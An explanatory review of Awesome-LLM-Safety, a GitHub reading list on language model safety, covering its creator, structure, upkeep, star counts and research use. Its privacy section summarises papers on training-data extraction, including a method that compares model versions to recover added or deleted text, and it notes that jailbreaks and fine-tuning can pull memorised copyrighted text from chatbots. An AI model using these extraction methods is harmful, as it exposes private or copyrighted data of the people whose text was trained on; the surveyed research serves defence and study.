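# Awesome-LLM-Safety: a GitHub reading list on language model safety

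## What is Awesome-LLM-Safety, and who runs it?

Awesome-LLM-Safety is a public reading list on the safety of large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots. LLMs learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. The list is on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and consists almost entirely of links, mostly to research papers but also to some articles, talks, tutorials and datasets. Zhenhong Zhou, then a master's student in Beijing, created it on 29 October 2023 under the user name ydyjya. At the top of *Awesome-LLM-Safety*, ydyjya (2023) writes that its aim is to give researchers, practitioners and enthusiasts insight into what these models mean for safety, what the difficulties are and what progress people have made.

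The list is a GitHub repository, a project folder in which GitHub records every change. Its front page, the README file, has a short selection of papers for each of six categories, including privacy and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse). In January 2025 no category had more than five papers there. Each category links to its own longer list in a folder called "subtopic". Zhou intends the front page for beginners and keeps "classic or influential papers" there. The longer lists are for researchers who follow one subject, and he promises to add new work to them as it appears and to fill in older work over time.

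### The awesome-list convention

The "awesome" in the title marks the project as an awesome list, which GitHub defines as a list of awesome things "curated by the community". People have made them on subjects from command-line programs to fantasy books. In *The Untold History of GitHub Awesome-Lists*, Reinitz used GitHub's records of file changes to trace how the practice began. The earliest example he found is awesome-php, a list of recommended code libraries for the programming language PHP, which Jamie York posted on 25 January 2012. For almost two years it was a gist, GitHub's format for sharing a single file, and it collected about 1,400 stars in that form.

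A star is a user's public bookmark of a repository. GitHub's *Saving repositories with stars* describes it as a way to find a project again and to thank its maintainer. *What's in a GitHub Star?* (Borges and Tulio Valente, 2018) reports that these are the main reasons developers give stars, and that three out of four developers look at the number of stars before they use a project or contribute to it. So stars bring a list more readers, even if the people who gave them haven't read much of it. Zhou's list had 1,137 stars on 31 January 2025.

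The convention took off in the summer of 2014. Vinta Chen started awesome-python on 28 June and credited awesome-php; lists for Ruby, Go and the command shell followed within ten days. By 8 July there were enough for Alexander Bayandin to make a list of the lists. Three days later Sindre Sorhus, a well-known open-source developer, started another, called "awesome", which became the main index. The idea had spread through sharing on social media. Reinitz had assumed that a conference prompted the lists, but learned there had been none after asking several of the early list makers.

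### Why people curate links on GitHub

GitHub was designed for writing software together, and a wiki seems a more natural home for a page of links. In *The appropriation of GitHub for curation*, Wu and co-authors (2017) asked the owners of such pages why they use GitHub anyway. They searched the site on 7 December 2015 for the phrase "curated list" and got 896 repositories. They found email addresses for 405 of the owners, wrote to 172 of them in random order, and interviewed 16 by text chat for 30 to 60 minutes each. They sorted the answers by theme. A second researcher independently sorted four of the interviews to check the results, and the two agreed reasonably well (a kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

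The most common motive was the owner's own convenience, which 15 of the 16 participants mentioned. They were tired of searching for the same pages again, or wanted one link to give anyone who asked. Ten wanted to help other people, often beginners, and five hoped for recognition from their peers. One participant reported that her list had helped her get her current job, though that was not why she started it. Thirteen said they chose GitHub for its audience and context, and nine because they already knew how to use it.

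Seven participants complained about the format, which usually puts everything on one README page with no search function of its own. Long lists put readers off. One participant was intimidated by a popular list on his subject, so he made a shorter one with only the entries he thought most useful. Five found their lists hard to maintain because links go out of date and good new material takes time to find. Another five had trouble attracting readers or contributors. Some participants wanted every list to have a section for beginners.

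Zhou's short front page partly meets that wish and deals with the complaint about length. It helps less with search, because the list is no longer on one page and a reader looking for a title in a browser has to try several files.

All this is suggestive at best for a list like Zhou's, because 14 of the 16 participants were professional software engineers, only one was a graduate student, and the owners of the most popular lists did not answer the invitation. In the README, Zhou explains why people should use the list but not why he made it.

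### Zhenhong Zhou

According to his homepage, Zhou studied for a bachelor's degree in data science at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications from 2018 to 2022, and began a master's in computer science there in September 2022. He had just started the second year of the master's when he created the repository. That same month he began an internship at Baichuan, a Chinese AI company. He spent most of 2024 as an intern at Tongyi, the AI arm of Alibaba, and then about half a year at A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency. He finished the master's in June 2025 and has been a PhD student under Yang Liu at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore since August 2025.

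He researches language model safety himself. He names jailbreaks, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and privacy as his particular interests, and the papers he selects for his homepage match them. He is first author of *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, which examines individual components of a model. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted it as a talk in 2025. Another of his papers uses a model's internal states to explain how alignment (making a model behave as its developers or users intend) and jailbreaks work. A third, from 2024, deals with privacy by measuring how much models memorize about particular entities.

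So Zhou chooses papers on jailbreaks and privacy as a specialist. His selected publications offer less evidence of expertise in misinformation or benchmark datasets, which the list also covers. None of his own papers was on the front page in January 2025, so he was not using it to advertise his research.

### How an entry gets in

Zhou asks people who want to suggest a single paper to open an issue, a public message attached to the repository. Anyone with a GitHub account can open one. The sender names the paper, and Zhou adds it to the file for its subtopic, which he promises to do quickly.

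Someone who has gathered the relevant papers from a whole conference prepares the new rows and sends them to Zhou as a pull request. According to GitHub's glossary, a contributor can first make a fork, a personal copy of the repository, and change it without affecting the original. The pull request then proposes the change to the owner, and if the owner accepts it, GitHub merges the new rows into the list. Zhou requires only that additions follow the existing format.

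The front page records one contribution of this size. In May 2024 Zhou thanked two users, zhrli324 and feqHe, for a collection of papers from NAACL 2024, a conference on computational linguistics. Neither profile gives a real name. On GitHub, zhrli324 has a fork of Zhou's list and feqHe has a fork of zhrli324's copy, so the two quite possibly put the collection together before it reached Zhou. Both forks also have what looks like an older description of the list, with "security-related" papers where Zhou now has "safety-related".

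Under the heading "Advertisement", Zhou invites people with recent work to email him for a promotional spot on the front page for up to one month. He does not say whether he charges for the spot or how he would choose between two requests. The spot was empty in January 2025.

### What the selection rules cover

ydyjya's stated rules are mostly about where to place entries. A resource that fits several categories appears under each of them. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common human falsehoods, is therefore on the front page twice, under misinformation and under datasets. Zhou also applies this rule to the list itself, giving it a row in all six categories. Front-page entries are in date order.

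He is much vaguer about quality. He does not define "classic or influential" or set a threshold for citations or peer review, and several front-page papers are preprints, which their authors posted without waiting for a journal or conference. He invites submissions from people who have "completed an insightful work", so authors can put forward their own papers, but he does not say on what grounds he would reject a paper or how he would take one off the list. He also describes the collection as both the "most comprehensive" and carefully selected. Those aims are in tension, and he probably means that the front page is selective and the subtopic files are comprehensive.

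Sorhus requires more before he will admit a list to the main index. People preparing submissions pasted his requirements, as they stood up to mid-2024, into *Incubate*, a GitHub discussion thread for unfinished lists. A list had to be at least 30 days old and have a Creative Commons licence, which tells others how they may reuse it, and a separate file of guidelines for contributors. Entries needed a description unless the title was clear enough alone. Whoever submitted the list also had to review at least two other pending submissions and point out faults in them; just writing "looks good" did not count. These requirements build on *The awesome manifesto*, the convention's general guidelines, under which a list should contain only items that its owner or another contributor can personally recommend, with a comment on why each is included.

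Zhou's list, as it stood in January 2025, would not have met the main index's requirements. The record of the repository from that month shows a README but no licence or contribution file. The front-page tables give each paper's date, institution, place of publication and title but no description, although Zhou promises a brief introduction to each item. The capital letters in the list's name also break a rule. According to the same record, six other lists link to Awesome-LLM-Safety, but the main index does not.

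That absence should not count for much, because owners have to apply and there is no sign that Zhou ever did. The index has also been closed at times. In a note that Ecosyste.ms' *awesome* reproduces without a date, Sorhus says he has stopped taking submissions until he can catch up with the existing ones. The requirements have since become stricter. According to the website ghtrends, by 2026 applicants had to review four other submissions, and Sorhus refused AI-generated lists. According to the same account, a place on the index only shows that a list met the requirements on the day it was added, since nobody checks afterwards whether the owner has maintained it.

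### How much of a community?

Awesome-LLM-Safety has one owner, so GitHub's phrase "curated by the community" fits it loosely. In the README, ydyjya mostly writes "we", but the email address is Zhou's, and he switches to "I" when he offers the promotional spot. He thanks only two helpers by name there, the people behind the NAACL collection.

There may well be other contributors, since someone who suggested a paper through a GitHub issue would not necessarily be mentioned on the front page. Zhou also keeps a Chinese version of that page and links to a discussion group on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, and suggestions made there aren't recorded on GitHub. Other people can propose papers, but Zhou decides which ones to include.

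In *Understanding how GitHub supports curation repositories*, Wu, Kropczynski and colleagues (2018) studied 49 popular link collections of this kind, each with more than 500 stars, using GitHub's activity logs from October 2013 to August 2014. Individuals owned most of them, and many of those owners had been little known on the site beforehand. Typically, only the contributor and the owner discussed a proposed change, and the researchers doubted that two people's opinions could represent those of a large community. Most pull requests added links and few removed any, which leaves the owner to remove links.

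## What does the list contain?

In January 2025 the front page had one table for general discussion, followed by six categories. It had 23 entries but only 21 different papers, because two were listed twice. One was TruthfulQA. The other was *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, by Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021). Zhou listed this paper, which is about removing repeated text from training data, under both Privacy and Defenses & Mitigation.

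Each category has a table of papers, followed by a table of tutorials, articles, talks and other lists. Zhou doesn't define the categories, so the scopes below are inferred from their entries.

| Category | Scope | Papers | Other resources | A typical entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety & Security Discussions | Risks from advanced AI in general | 1 | 0 | A 2024 article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks |
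| Security & Discussion | Safety training, why it fails, and governance | 4 | 4 | OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions |
| Privacy | Leaks of training data and ways to reduce them | 5 | 2 | The paper by Lee and colleagues on repeated text |
| Truthfulness & Misinformation | False statements and invented facts | 3 | 3 | TruthfulQA |
| JailBreak & Attacks | Getting a model to misbehave or reveal its training data | 5 | 8 | A 2023 paper on attacks that carry over between models |
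| Defenses & Mitigation | Making models safer through training or cleaner data | 2 | 1 | Anthropic's 2022 paper on a helpful and harmless assistant |
| Datasets & Benchmark | Tests for toxic or false output | 3 | 3 | A 2020 set of prompts for measuring toxic output |
| Total | | 23 | 21 | |

The Privacy and JailBreak & Attacks categories together contain ten of the 23 papers, and Zhou researches both subjects. Defenses & Mitigation contains only two, including the paper on repeated text.

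Of the 21 other resources, six are links to the list itself, and another list, Awesome-LM-SSP, appears twice. That leaves 14 different resources, five of which are reading lists on GitHub. The rest include two datasets, a service that scores text for toxicity, an article by the AI researcher Lilian Weng and an hour-long introductory talk by Andrej Karpathy. Zhou gives the minute when the relevant part of the talk begins.

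### Where to find alignment

The list has no category for alignment. OpenAI's March 2022 paper on following instructions, which introduced InstructGPT, is under Security & Discussion. Anthropic's paper on a helpful and harmless assistant, published a month later, is under Defenses & Mitigation. Both describe much the same technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. A beginner who opens the defenses category to learn how companies make chatbots refuse harmful requests will find Anthropic's paper but not OpenAI's.

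Two more papers have "aligned" in their titles. Zhou put both under JailBreak & Attacks, where alignment is what attackers try to break.

Zhou's rule is that a resource goes under every category it fits, but he applies it to only two papers. *Jailbroken*, a 2023 paper on why safety training fails, is under Security & Discussion but not JailBreak & Attacks. A 2020 paper on extracting training data from language models is under JailBreak & Attacks but not Privacy, even though the four later papers in the privacy category all refer to it.

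The other four jailbreak papers cover text that overrides a developer's instructions, whether aligned models withstand inputs designed to fool them, attacks that carry over from one model to another, and finding jailbreaks in few attempts. The category also links to a Reddit community and a collection of jailbreak prompts.

### Privacy: memorization and model updates

The privacy category gives a fair idea of what a reader can learn from the front page. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) throughout its training text. Most of what it learns is general, such as grammar or common facts, but it can also store particular passages and later output them word for word, which researchers call memorization. This matters for privacy when a passage contains someone's phone number or medical details.

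All five papers cover such leaks or ways to reduce them. They date from December 2019 to February 2022, and most of the models in them are tiny by current standards, so the papers are best read as history.

*Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2019) examines what an attacker can learn by comparing a language model before and after an update. For each word in a phrase, the attacker subtracts the old model's probability from the new model's, then adds up the differences. A phrase with a high total probably comes from the data that the developer added. There are too many possible phrases to check them all, so the researchers built phrases one word at a time and kept only the highest-scoring ones at each step.

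To test this, they planted five-word phrases such as "NASA used deadly carbon devices" in the new data. They could recover planted phrases that made up only 0.0001% of the training data, or one word in a million. At that level, though, the method worked far better on phrases made of rare words. In one model trained on Reddit comments, such a phrase scored 2.83 out of 5, and a phrase mixing rare and common words scored 0.23.

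They also tested real text by adding messages from a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics to the Reddit comments. Given only the word "Turkey", the comparison returned "Turkey searched an American plane" as its second result. That phrase occurs six times in the messages and never in the comments. When they searched the updated model alone, the phrase was not among the first 10,000 results.

If a company retrains its model to remove data that someone asked it to delete, and releases the new version, anyone who still has the old version can compare the two and may recover the deleted text. The same risk arises when a company fine-tunes a public model (trains it further on a smaller dataset) on its own email, because the public model serves as the old version. Mixing harmless extra text into the update made almost no difference when the researchers retrained a model from scratch.

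### Removing repeated text

Text from the web contains many repeats. Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, a large collection of web pages. They wrote two tools to find such repeats. The first sorts every position in the dataset alphabetically by the text that follows it, which puts identical passages next to each other, and then removes repeats of 50 tokens or more. The second finds whole documents that are nearly the same, such as flight adverts that differ only in their cities and dates. C4's creators had already removed some duplicates, but the first tool still cut about 7% of the dataset's tokens.

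Lee and colleagues then trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns), one on the original C4 and one on the output of each tool. Each model wrote 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass through its training data, the model trained on the original C4 copied 1.9% of its tokens from C4 in passages of at least 50 tokens. The models trained on cleaned data copied 0.19% and 0.14%. They predicted new text about as well as the first model or better.

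Privacy was a side issue in this work. The researchers counted common phrases and phone numbers the same way, and warned that removing duplicates is not enough to protect things like bank passwords and medical records, which should never be in training data.

*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) studies an attack in which someone generates a lot of text from a model and then picks out the parts that look memorized. A passage that occurs ten times in the training data appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as one that occurs once. For passages that occur only once, the attack's methods for picking out memorized text did hardly better than guessing.

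Kandpal and colleagues also found that a model trained on data without duplicates reproduced about 20 times less of its training data. They tested two of the models that Lee and colleagues had trained, so this result does not independently confirm the tenfold drop. The two figures probably differ because one team counted distinct passages of 400 characters and the other counted all tokens in copied passages.

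Removing duplicates soon became normal practice. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which describes an open model released that year, reports that every larger model then known, except GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, either had some form of duplicate removal or was too poorly documented for outsiders to tell.

### Training with a privacy guarantee

Removing duplicates makes leaks less likely but guarantees nothing about any one person's data. Differential privacy does offer a guarantee, which is that adding or removing one record can change the result of training only by a limited amount. Formally, a training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

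P[M(X) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε · P[M(X′) ∈ Y] + δ

for any two datasets X and X′ that differ by one record and any set Y of possible results. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 3, one record can make a result up to about 20 times as likely (leaving δ aside). With ε = 8 the factor is almost 3,000, which is a weak promise on paper.

*Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (Li, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) shows that large models can be fine-tuned privately and still perform well. The usual method limits how far each training example can move the model and then adds random noise. Many researchers thought this would ruin large models, because the total noise grows with the number of parameters. Li, Tramèr and colleagues started with models that had already learned general language from public text, and found that larger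 models did better than smaller ones after private fine-tuning. Using far more examples per training step than normal also helped, because the noise then matters less relative to what the model learns from the examples.

In one task, GPT-2 had to turn tables of facts about restaurants into sentences. Li and colleagues scored the results with BLEU, which measures how closely a text matches ones written by people. The model scored 61.5 with ε = 3 and 63.2 with ε = 8, compared with 69.5 without privacy. Private training lowered the score, but by much less than people had come to expect.

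The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, not personal information in the web pages used to pretrain GPT-2. It still suits a company that wants to fine-tune a public model on its own email, one of the cases that Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues had shown to be risky.

### How much do models memorize?

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tried to measure how much of their training data language models memorize. They gave a model the start of a passage from its training data and let it pick the most likely next token each time. They counted the passage as memorized if the next 50 tokens (about 25 words) matched the original exactly. By this test, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J had memorized at least 1% of its training data. An earlier attack on GPT-2 had found only about 600 memorized passages, or 0.00000015% of the data.

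"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" found that memorization increases with the size of the model, the number of copies in the training data and the length of the prompt. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of memorized passages by 19 percentage points. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after 450. The sample contained far more repeated passages than usual, so these percentages are useful for comparison but not as estimates of total memorization.

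To check whether larger models were just better at guessing, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages correctly, while a model of similar size that had trained on them completed 40%, so most of the effect was memorization.

A model reproduces much of what it has memorized only when prompted with a long stretch of the original text, so an outside auditor needs the training data to find the memorized text.

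More recent work suggests that repetition in the training data still matters, but much more for some models than for others. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports results for several open models, again with 50-token continuations. Comma reproduced the original text in 0.9% of attempts when the passage occurred once in its training data and in 48.5% when it occurred ten times or more, though the second figure comes from only 26 prompts. For OLMo 3, the rates were 0.2% and 2.8%, the latter from 211 prompts.

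Researchers have also become stricter about what counts as memorization. ChatGPT can repeat a *Star Trek* quotation when asked, but it can also repeat prose that somebody has just written, so repetition alone doesn't show memorization. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore recommends running the same test on comparable text from outside the training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences.

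The problem extends beyond small research models. Some leading commercial models have memorized enormous amounts of copyrighted text, according to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026). Models aligned to act as chatbots tend not to reveal this text under standard tests, but jailbreaks and fine-tuning can make them do so. Researchers have used fine-tuning to extract pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT. A reader who wants to understand current leaks therefore needs both the privacy and the jailbreak categories.

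### Errors on the front page

Most of the mistakes on the front page are minor. Six links lead back to the page they are on, and one of these is the only "other resource" under Defenses & Mitigation. In the general discussion table, two column headings are swapped, so 25 authors are listed under "Publication" and *Science* is under "Authors". The contents menu lists a "Scholars" section that does not exist and omits the general discussion table.

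A bigger problem is that three of the eight other resources under JailBreak & Attacks link to the blog of Repello, a security vendor. Zhou credits Weng and Karpathy for their contributions but doesn't name Repello, so a beginner could easily mistake its posts for neutral guides.

All three also have doubtful dates. Zhou writes the year before the month, so the "12.10" beside two of them would mean October 2012, long before such chatbots existed. They follow an entry from September 2024, so they probably date from late that year. The third post is dated February 2023, but its web address includes "2024". Perhaps someone replaced an older link and forgot to change the date. Context Awesome, a website that tracks awesome lists, still had both "12.10" dates on a later, undated page, and listed those entries first in the category.

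### The longer lists

ydyjya labels the links to the subtopic files "Latest&Comprehensive". Five of the six end in ".md", the usual ending for formatted text files on GitHub. The one for defenses has no ending, so it may not work. The January 2025 record of the repository reproduces only the front page, and so gives neither the length nor the format of these files.

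## How up to date is the list, and who uses it?

The newest paper on the repository's front page dates from May 2024, and the page looked much the same two years later, although ydyjya writes in the README that the repository is "constantly updated" to give readers the most current information. Somebody was still changing files in the repository in 2025.

| Date of reading | Last change to the repository | Stars | Forks |
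|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | unknown | 852 | 48 |
| 31 January 2025 | 24 January 2025 | 1,137 | 58 |
| Undated, probably around August 2025 | four days earlier | 1,508 | unknown |
| June 2026 | unknown | about 1,900 | unknown |

The September 2024 figures come from Zhou's own profile on GitHub, and the later ones from websites that track repositories.

### Changes to the repository

Zhou started the list in October 2023. The "News" heading on its front page has had only one item, the NAACL papers from May 2024, but the repository kept changing after that. A tracking service recorded it on 31 January 2025, when its most recent change was a week old.

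Another tracker, SourcePulse, has a page on ydyjya's list that gives the last change as four days old. The page has no date, but it is probably from around August 2025. It describes the repository as created "1 year ago", which should mean less than two years and so puts the page before late October 2025. The list had also gained 371 stars since the end of January, which would take almost seven months at the current rate SourcePulse gives, 165 stars in 90 days.

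### Changes to the front page

Zhou seems to have changed the repository on 24 January 2025 without changing its front page. A copy of the front page from 6 January already has the same entries as the version from the end of the month. He may have been working on the subtopic files, which he promises to keep current.

Of the 21 different papers on the front page, 17 were already out when Zhou created the list. The other four are two surveys on hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) from November 2023, an OpenAI paper on governing AI agents from December 2023 and the *Science* article from May 2024. The newest paper on jailbreaks is from October 2023. Nothing under Privacy, Defenses & Mitigation or Datasets & Benchmark is newer than April 2022. The other resources are a little newer. One is from September 2024 and the Repello posts are probably from later that year,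 so the front page was still gaining links that autumn or winter.

In Zhou's defence, he reserves the front page for classic and influential papers, which go out of date more slowly than news. But the field is growing very fast. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of new papers on LLM safety at nearly 50,000 within two years of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Even a list of classics should have gained a few entries since then.

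In June 2026 Context Awesome showed the same headings as the front page of January 2025. It also showed a sample of 12 entries, all of which were already there in January 2025. Only one of the 12 was a paper, so Zhou could have added papers to the category tables that didn't appear in the sample. Still, the selection of papers had probably not changed for two years.

SourcePulse's description of the list as "actively updated with recent publications" is weak evidence that it is current. The summary's only example is the NAACL 2024 collection, which was probably more than a year old when the summary was written, and the wording closely follows Zhou's README. GitHub is a better check because it shows the date of the last change next to each file, so visitors can see whether Zhou has kept up the subtopic file they want to use.

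### Who contributes?

Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / ydyjya / awesome-llm-safety issue stats* lists 12 issues and 14 pull requests up to about March 2025, all but three of them from the last twelve months of that period. Eleven accounts opened the issues and eleven others sent the pull requests, far more than the two helpers whom Zhou thanks on the front page.

Issues took four days on average to close, which fits Zhou's promise to add suggested papers quickly. But the average leaves out issues that were still open, and an owner can close an issue without adding anything. Pull requests took seven days, and only four of the 14 were merged into the list. Zhou didn't necessarily turn down the other ten, since some may still have been waiting and he could have copied rows from others by hand.

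Ecosyste.ms also shows that Zhou has had some help running the list. HowieHwong, a user who opened two of the issues, is a collaborator, which on GitHub means that an owner invited them to work on the repository. It is unclear how much HowieHwong has changed.

Around August 2025, SourcePulse counted one new issue and no new pull requests in the previous 30 days. The list had received an average of about two contributions a month in the year to March 2025. At that rate, one month without pull requests is only weak evidence that activity has slowed.

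### What the stars show

The list gained 1,137 stars in its first 15 months, or about 75 a month. It gained roughly another 760 in the 16 and a half months from the end of January 2025 to June 2026, or about 46 a month. The June star count is rounded to the nearest hundred, so the true rate could be from about 42 to 51, but growth has clearly slowed.

This is common. Borges and Tulio Valente found that the 5,000 repositories with the most stars in January 2017 tended to gain stars fastest right after release, before growth settled down. They also grouped the repositories by growth over one year. A typical repository in the slowest group, which contained 58% of them, gained about 20% more stars that year, compared with 64% in the next group. At 46 stars a month, Zhou's list would have grown by nearly half from its January 2025 total within a year, which places it between these two groups.

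The list may have lost some readers because its front page is out of date. When Borges and Tulio Valente asked people who ran slow-growing projects why growth was slow, 14 of the 26 who replied mentioned poor maintenance or low activity, and four mentioned a lack of promotion. Among fast-growing projects, promotion was the most common explanation, so a high star count can reflect publicity as much as maintenance.

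The number of stars is also a poor measure of how many people use a project. Most developers star a project to show appreciation or to find it again. In Borges and Tulio Valente's survey of 791 developers, only 36.7% said they were using the project or had used it. If the same share held for Zhou's list, about 700 of its 1,900 stars would come from people who had used it. This is a very rough guess, because most projects in the survey were software, and using a page of links is harder to define.

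The number of watchers is a more direct sign that few people follow the list closely. GitHub users can "watch" a repository to get notifications about its activity. At the end of January 2025, Zhou's list had 1,137 stars but only 18 watchers. Some researchers surely come back to it without notifications, but the gap suggests that most people saved the list and didn't come back. The star total is also a poor measure of how many people still read the list, because a star stays until the person who gave it removes it.

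### How it compares with similar lists

The list closest to Zhou's in popularity is Awesome-LM-SSP, which covers the safety, security and privacy of large models. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / ThuCCSLab / Awesome-LM-SSP* gives it 1,576 stars and 102 forks around late July 2025, slightly more stars than Zhou's list had at about the same time. It gained its stars faster, since Zhou's front page dates it to January 2024, about three months after he started his own list.

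The growth of *Awesome-LM-SSP* has slowed too. By February 2026 it had 1,866 stars, only 33 of them from the previous 30 days, according to SourcePulse. Its maintainers had changed it two days earlier. Since an actively maintained list slowed in the same way, neglect is probably not the main reason Zhou's did. Fewer people may be looking for lists of this kind, or most of those who want one may already have found it.

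At 33 stars a month, Awesome-LM-SSP would have reached about 2,000 by June 2026, just ahead of Zhou's list. Awesome-Jailbreak-on-LLMs, which covers a single subject, had about 1,400 that month, according to Context Awesome's *awesome-jailbreak-on-llms*. So Zhou's list is one of the more popular in its field but doesn't stand out.

### Use in research

The best evidence that researchers have relied on the list is a March 2026 study by Chu and colleagues. They studied the quality of the code behind LLM safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models or methods, and why some benchmarks become popular. They covered jailbreaks, hallucination and prompt injection, in which an attacker adds text to a model's input to mislead it, over the period from ChatGPT's launch to 1 November 2024.

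The researchers searched Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar for benchmarks, found 39 papers, and kept 31 after reading them. They also needed ordinary papers on the same subjects for comparison, but searching didn't work for these. A query about hallucination alone returned about 37,100 papers, most of which mentioned the subject only as background.

They instead used four GitHub lists that they describe as actively maintained. One was Zhou's, and the others were Awesome-LM-SSP, Awesome LLM Security from the company Corca AI, and llm-sp by Chawin Sitawarin. They picked 382 papers from the lists by hand, leaving out benchmarks and surveys. Of these papers, 246 were about jailbreaks, 103 about hallucination and 33 about prompt injection.

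Chu and colleagues then checked the four lists against their own systematic search. Together, the lists included all 31 benchmarks the search had found and no others that qualified.

The check shows much less about Zhou's list alone. The researchers report the result for the four lists together and don't say how many of the 31 benchmarks or the 382 papers were in each, so Zhou's list could have had all of the benchmarks or only a few. The lists also aren't independent. Zhou links to two of the other three on his front page, and the organisers of Awesome-LM-SSP acknowledge several earlier lists as inspiration, so a paper in one could easily have ended up in another. The check also stops at November 2024 and leaves out privacy, one of Zhou's specialities.

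Papers from lists like these are not a random sample, because maintainers tend to notice work that is already well known. Chu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their findings as applying to "high-visibility LLM safety research". They argue that the bias affects benchmarks and ordinary papers equally, since both come from the same lists. That argument is weak, because the lists included every benchmark the search found, so the maintainers' choices did not affect that group, whereas they had selected the ordinary papers from a much larger number.

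Their other, better argument is that less prominent papers would have had fewer citations, so comparing the benchmarks with average papers would have made the benchmarks look more influential. This supports the comparison of influence, but it doesn't show whether the code behind listed papers is typical.

Chu and colleagues also compared how quickly each benchmark's code gained stars with how quickly its paper gained citations. The correlation was 0.47, where 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated and 1 that they were identical. Benchmarks with a highly cited author tended to have more stars, but stars were not significantly linked to the quality of the code. Stars may work differently for a reading list, but they probably don't track quality much better.

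There is no comparable evidence that universities use Zhou's list in teaching.

### Links from other lists

Four of the six lists that linked to Awesome-LLM-Safety in January 2025 are broad collections, and their links are a weak endorsement. One, ultimate-awesome, repeats Zhou's description word for word and files the list under "TeX Lists", though TeX is a typesetting system unrelated to language model safety. A program seems to have done the sorting. Another, awesome-awesome-llm, gives Awesome-LLM-Safety five stars out of five but no reasons.

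The other two links are more significant because they come from specialists. One is from Awesome-Jailbreak-on-LLMs, whose owner, yueliu1999, has also opened an issue on Zhou's list. The other is from a list of papers on harmful fine-tuning, which undoes a model's safety training. In June 2026, Context Awesome's *awesome_llm-harmful-fine-tuning-papers* still showed Zhou's list among the fine-tuning list's recommended resources on LLM safety, next to Awesome-LM-SSP. Zhou links back to the fine-tuning list from his front page, so the recommendation may be partly a courtesy.

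In March 2026, well into his first year as a PhD student, Zhou still listed Awesome-LLM-Safety first among the projects on his homepage.

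## How well does the list work as a way into the field?

In the README, ydyjya describes the list as "a compass for grasping the big picture" for beginners and a way for experienced researchers to stay informed and fill gaps in their knowledge. The front page only partly gives beginners that overview, and researchers now have better tools.

### What a beginner gets

The front page is a good length for a beginner, who could read all 21 of its papers over a few months. The order is less helpful. Zhou sorts each category by date, which helps readers follow the history of a subject but doesn't show them which category to open first or which papers are hard. The privacy category, for example, starts with the 2019 paper on what model updates leak. The paper's method only makes sense to someone who already knows that a language model gives every possible next word a probability. The next paper,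 on repeated text, is much easier to start with.

The bigger problem is the list's lack of explanation. By contrast, MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week curriculum from a student group at MIT, starts with the basics of machine learning, then covers trends in AI before alignment. Participants meet weekly in small groups with an experienced teaching assistant. The page for the session on human feedback, *Week 2*, opens with the question of how developers can get an AI system to pursue what people care about rather than an imperfect stand-in for it, then lists what participants should be able to explain by the end.

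Someone who has read that paragraph knows what to look for in OpenAI's 2022 paper on following instructions, but Zhou's front page lists the paper without a description.

### Comparison with a Harvard course

A beginner also needs to know what the field is working on now. In *CS 2881R* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, sets out 13 lectures for a graduate course on AI safety at Harvard. His course is a reasonable yardstick because another graduate course, the Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety* in Toronto, recommends his lecture notes.

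| Lecture, autumn 2025 | What Zhou's front page has |
|---|---|
| Introduction | The general discussion table, with one article |
| Modern LLM training | No category, but OpenAI's paper on following instructions |
| Jailbreaks, prompt injection and security | The category JailBreak & Attacks |
| Model specifications (a developer's written rules for a model's behaviour) | Nothing |
| Content policies | No category, but datasets and a scoring service for toxic text |
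| Recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI) | Nothing |
| Capabilities versus safety | Nothing |
| Scheming, reward hacking and deception | No category, but TruthfulQA |
| Economic impacts | Nothing |
| Interpretability | Nothing |
| Emotional reliance and persuasion, with regulation and audits | Nothing on persuasion, two items on governance |
| Military and surveillance uses | Nothing |
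| Possible futures | The article in *Science* on extreme risks |

Only the lecture on jailbreaks has its own category, and the match there is very good. One of the guest lecturers was Nicholas Carlini, who wrote or co-wrote at least three of the papers on Zhou's front page. But the lecture also covered how companies protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft, which is not on the front page.

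Six of the course's 13 lectures have no match in the list. Some of these omissions are reasonable, since Zhou's subject is the safety of language models and he never set out to cover military uses or the economy. The course, in turn, has no lecture on privacy, which has five papers on the list's front page.

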